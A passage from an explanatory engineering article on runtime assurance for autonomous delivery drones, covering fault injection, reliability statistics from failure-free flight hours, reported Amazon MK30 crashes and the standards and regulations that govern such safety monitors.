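| Position, distance and charge are right within their stated errors | Comparison with independent measurements in all permitted conditions | One error above the limit |
| The safe controller keeps the drone in its safe set | A proof, and flights that start at the edge of the set | The drone leaves the set under the safe controller |
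| The takeover comes early enough | A reachability calculation, and measurements of the strongest acceleration | A movement that the calculation had ruled out |
| The modules do not defeat each other | Contracts with time and energy limits, and tests in which both modules act | A landing that exceeds its time or energy limit |
| The code matches the model in the proof | Proofs about the code, reviews and tests of message orders | The program accepts a command that the model forbids |
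| Every trusted program runs on time | Worst-case execution times and a scheduling analysis | One late run, even if the drone hits nothing |

Most of these signs can appear before anyone gets hurt. If the safe controller misses its deadline in an open field, the timing claim is false, and the assessor should treat the flight as a failed test.

Bloomfield and Rushby separate validating the requirements from verifying the system. Validation means deciding whether a drone that met its requirements would be safe in its surroundings, and it always involves judgement. In verification, engineers show that the specifications satisfy the requirements, that the implementation satisfies the specifications, and that anything else in the implementation does no unacceptable harm. A third-party planning library, for example, contains many functions that the drone doesn't need. The route checker stops bad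 routes, but it can't stop the library from using up the computer's memory, so the assessor also needs evidence that the trusted programs have their own memory.

### Fault injection

In ordinary flights the protection may rarely have to act. Fault injection tests it more often by breaking a component on purpose. For the example drone, testers could do the following:

- Planner: send routes through buildings, routes with corners too sharp for the drone, or no route at all.
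- Perception: delete an obstacle, move it 3 metres further away, repeat an old image, or keep changing an object's label.
- Battery gauge: add 5 points to the reading, then 8, or freeze it.
- Scheduler: delay the safe controller by 0.05 seconds, then by 0.3, or overload the processor.

The changing label comes from a real accident in March 2018, when an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, the car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and never correctly predicted her path. A test that only deletes objects would not reproduce this fault.

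Some of these faults are within the limits the proof allows for, such as a gauge that reads 5 points too high. The drone must survive those every time. A gauge that reads 8 points too high is outside the limits, so the proof does not cover it, and the test shows how the drone fails and whether a monitor raises an alarm first. Testers should also combine faults, for example by blocking the descent when the battery is low.

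For each test, testers should record the drone's true position from an independent instrument, the times of the fault, the takeover and the safe controller's first command, the smallest distance to any obstacle, and the charge left at touchdown. These records can reveal a problem even if the drone hits nothing. Suppose the example drone flies at a wall at a steady 8 m/s and the safe controller takes over. The takeover distance is 11.66 metres, the position may be wrong by 0.3 metres, the drone travels 1.6 metres during the permitted delay of 0.2 seconds, and braking takes another 8 metres. The drone should therefore stop at least 1.76 metres from the wall. If it stops 1 metre away, one of the claims is false. The safe controller may have been late, or the brakes may have been weaker than assumed.

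The number of takeovers is a poor measure of safety. It falls when the decision module triggers fewer unnecessary takeovers, but also when perception misses obstacles. And a takeover doesn't show that the drone avoided a collision. SOTER's simulated drone crashed 34 times because safe controllers ran too late. FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* reports that in November 2025, Amazon's MK30 delivery drone made what Amazon calls a safe contingent landing, but only after clipping an internet cable in Waco, Texas. A better measure is the share of dangerous situations, identified independently of the drone's own software, in which the drone met its requirements.

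Amazon tests this fallback by simulating failures and obstructing the landing area. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* (2025) describes one such test, which ended in a crash in Pendleton, Oregon, on 21 February 2025. Testers had put a cart in the delivery area, and an employee flew a second drone above the MK30. The MK30 detected the second drone, descended to avoid it and struck the cart. After landing, it took off again unprompted, began to oscillate and crashed. The report gives the probable cause as a failure to keep clear of an obstacle, which led to a loss of control.

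This test was useful because it put two dangers on opposite sides of the drone. The drone might have passed separate tests with only the cart or only the second drone. The unplanned take-off also shows why testers should keep recording after touchdown.

### What 3,000 hours without a failure can show

Suppose the example drone flies for 3,000 hours without breaking either requirement. If failures occur independently at a constant rate of λ per hour, the probability of having none in T hours is

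e^(−λT)

If a drone fails at a constant rate of λ per hour, its chance of flying T hours without a failure falls to 5% when λT is about 3. For a drone that has flown 3,000 hours without failing, that rate is about 1 failure per 1,000 hours. At any higher rate, a failure-free run this long would happen less than 5% of the time, so the assessor can claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1 in 1,000 hours. One failure in those 3,000 hours would weaken the claim to about 1 in 630.

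One failure in 1,000 hours is a poor result for a fleet. At that rate, fifty drones that each fly 4 hours a day would have a failure every five days. Bloomfield and Rushby put the target for catastrophic failures in commercial aircraft at about one in a billion hours. They estimate that supporting that target with tests alone would take around 115,000 years, or more than a century with 1,000 aircraft flying continuously.

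The 3,000 hours must also represent how the drone will be used. If 5% of those hours are in strong wind, the drone has flown only 150 hours in it, which is enough to support a claim that it fails less than about once every 50 hours in strong wind. Flights made before a software update are also less representative, because they tested different software.

Proofs and reviews can strengthen the evidence from failure-free operation. If an assessor knows only that a system has run for n hours without failing, Bloomfield and Rushby put the chance of another n hours without failure at about 50%. But if proofs and reviews have already made the assessor 95% confident that the system contains no dangerous fault, it is likely to run for another 10n hours without failing. Operators can then start with a few drones and use the first year's experience to justify a larger fleet in the second.

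That prior confidence has to come from understanding how the system works, so Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that anyone can have it in systems with learned components. This is a strong practical argument for runtime assurance, which requires such confidence only in the trusted parts of each module, their inputs and their assumptions. The assessor can also keep some of the evidence when the planner changes, as long as the same checks confine the new planner. That evidence can't be kept after a change to the software that measures distance or height, because the decision module relies on those measurements.

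Fault injection can add evidence about rare situations. If the drone survives all 3,000 injected dangers, its chance of failing in such a situation is below about 1 in 1,000, with 95% confidence. If a real danger arises once every 10 hours, that means less than about one failure per 10,000 hours. But the testers chose the dangers, so the figure applies only if real ones resemble them.

### Two drones and a crane

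On 1 October 2025, two MK30s hit the same mobile crane in Tolleson, Arizona. Nobody was hurt. NTSB Reports' *October 1, 2025 · Amazon Com Services MK30 · N791PA* (2025), an unofficial copy of the factual report on the second drone, gives no probable cause, but it does give the times:

- 05:30: The crane arrives at the building site.
- 06:58: Amazon's ground crew scans the surroundings from rooftop height and finds no obstruction.
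- 07:30 to 08:00: Workers erect the crane.
- 09:49: The crane operator feels the first drone hit.
- 09:56: The second drone leaves the delivery centre.
- 09:58: The second drone hits the crane.

The planned route was about 200 feet above the ground, and the crane operator estimated that the boom reached about 197 feet. If both figures were exact, the drones would have cleared it by 3 feet. The operator estimated the impacts at 150 to 165 feet, so the drones may have been lower than planned.

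The failed claim was an assumption about the environment. Amazon's crews scanned the area in the morning and again around midday, which protects drones only from obstacles that take longer than the gap between scans to appear, and this crane went up in half an hour.

An RTA module that relied on the map would not have helped, because the crane wasn't on the map. The drone needed to detect the boom in flight early enough to avoid it. Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025) gives the MK30's speed as about 67 miles an hour, or 30 m/s. At that speed, an aircraft with the example drone's brakes would need 112 metres to stop. By the lidar rule for the air taxi, beams must be no more than about a quarter of a degree apart to guarantee detecting a solid object 1 metre wide at that distance. A lattice boom is harder to detect because beams can pass through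 the gaps. FLYING reports that the MK30 is designed to make a contingent landing when it meets an unexpected obstacle. The factual report does not explain why this feature didn't prevent the collisions.

A much simpler rule could have prevented the second collision by automatically stopping all departures on a route when contact with one drone was lost. The second drone took off about seven minutes after the first hit the crane, so under this rule it would have stayed on the ground.

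### Motors that stopped in mid-air

In Pendleton on 16 December 2024, two Amazon MK30 drones shut down their propellers during test flights, one at 217 feet and the other, four minutes later, at 183 feet. RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*, which reproduces part of the NTSB's record, gives the probable cause as a wrong altitude indication from a recent software update, which led to a loss of power. According to Claims Journal, faulty lidar readings caused the software to register the drones as landed. The article attributes this to rain, but FLYING reports that the NTSB found there had been no rain, so the trigger remains uncertain.

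Here the claim about the drone's measurements failed. An RTA module that used the same height measurement would not have helped, because it would have classified the drone as on the ground with its motors off, which is one of the safest states. A takeover after the shutdown would also have come too late, because the safe controller would have had to restart the motors and stop the fall within about 3.7 seconds, the time a drone takes to fall 217 feet if air resistance is ignored.

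The protection therefore has to act before the shutdown, for example by keeping the motors running unless a different kind of sensor confirms that the drone has landed. The previous model, the MK27, had two metal switches underneath that were pushed in on touchdown. An anonymous source told the reporters that the MK27's software accepted a landing only if two of its three sensors agreed. Amazon left the switches out of the MK30. It disputes that they would have prevented the crashes, and says it has since combined several sensor inputs so that one wrong lidar reading can't cause an accident. If the published account is right, a working two-out-of-three vote would have kept the motors running, because the other two sensors would have contradicted the lidar.

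### Can a check be better than its model of the world?

Bloomfield and Rushby's main objection to many runtime checks applies to both accidents. A system that acts in the world needs a model of it, such as a map or a list of nearby objects, and these checks compare proposed actions with that model. If the model is wrong, even a perfectly verified check can approve a fatal action.

The problem is worst when a neural network builds the model, because engineers usually have no specification to verify it against. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore distinguish systems with assured guards, which use no machine learning for perception or action, from systems with unassured guards. Their example of an assured guard is a geofence, because conventional navigation and guidance systems can detect when an aircraft is about to leave its permitted airspace and turn it back. The example drone's battery module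 could also qualify, but its obstacle module could not if it relied on a neural network to process camera images.

A second network trained on different data gives only weak assurance, because an obstacle that one network misses is often hard for the other to detect. If each network misses one obstacle in 10,000 and their errors are independent, both miss the same obstacle one time in 100 million. If the second network instead misses a tenth of the obstacles that the first has missed, both miss one in 100,000, a thousand times as many. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that no feasible test can show that the errors are independent.

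They still see a use for learned guards. Simple assured guards tend to respond crudely, for example with emergency braking, and may do so too often. A learned guard can deal with most dangers earlier and more gently, so the assured guard rarely has to act. They also suggest using several assured guards, each for a narrow set of conditions, and an assured detector to choose between them. A drone might use one guard among buildings and another above the rooftops.

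Defenders of runtime assurance reply that the system doesn't have to trust its model of the world completely. Zheng and colleagues want perception to report the evidence for each object, its uncertainty, how long the information stays valid and the conditions under which it is reliable. When those conditions no longer hold, the runtime layer can switch to the safe controller. *GURU* adds that a learned model's confidence can't replace an independent check, because the model may be highly confident and wrong in conditions it has never encountered.

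This works well for failures that leave a trace, such as a blinded camera or two sensors that disagree. It does not cover Bloomfield and Rushby's hardest case, in which the network is confidently wrong and nothing contradicts it. Zheng and colleagues accept that perception errors spread into the model of the world and that better perception alone can't remove all the uncertainty. For collisions, the assessor should therefore require a detection channel without machine learning, and give a camera network credit only for making takeovers less frequent. The December crashes suggest that the assessor should also ask for an independent source for any measurement whose failure alone could make the drone fall, whether or not a neural network produces it.

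### What standards and regulators accept

ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), known as F3269, describes the same architecture as an RTA module. It calls the advanced controller a complex function and the safe controller a recovery function, and it divides the decision module into a safety monitor and a switch. It also adds an input manager, which checks data before the other trusted parts use them, for example by comparing independent measurements with a known model of how they should behave. If a drone's lidar indicated ground level while its barometer still indicated 66 metres, this check would catch the contradiction.

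Under the standard, the RTA system has failed if the aircraft leaves its predefined bounds, whatever the complex function did. The system covers only conditions in which the monitor can detect the danger and a recovery function can deal with it. If one aircraft has several RTA systems, the standard requires their outputs to be independent. The example drone's obstacle and battery modules would meet this requirement but could still conflict over height, so the assessor needs more evidence than the standard requires.

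To comply, the designer derives requirements from the standard, adds them to the aircraft's specification and verifies them with accepted engineering methods. A separate safety assessment determines how rigorous that work must be. The standard is also meant to let designers upgrade the complex function after certification with few changes to the approval. It does not cover integrating hardware and software.

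Regulators have moved more slowly. *GURU*, an engineering paper from a company that sells such systems, reviewed the texts on learned components in 2026 and found that they agree on an independent monitor, hard limits and human oversight but do not form a single certification regime. The position for the example drone is as follows:

| Text | Status | What it accepts as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| ASTM F3269 | ASTM lists the 2021 edition as active | Verified requirements for the trusted parts |
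| Machine-learning guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) | Concept papers and roadmaps | A documented development process for the learned part, with independent verification |
| Joint process standard from SAE International and EUROCAE, two standards bodies | In development in 2026 | The same kind of process evidence, though the final requirements may change |
| US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) rule for drones beyond visual line of sight, Part 108 | Proposed as of November 2025 | Not settled while the rule was a proposal |

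Without a general rule, the FAA has approved such operations one at a time. Amazon flew in Tolleson under an FAA exemption, and in March 2025 the agency approved the company's changes to the MK30's altitude sensing. The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association cited the crane collisions in its response to the proposed Part 108. It argued that two crashes into the same obstacle within minutes pointed to a systemic problem that the FAA had to examine.
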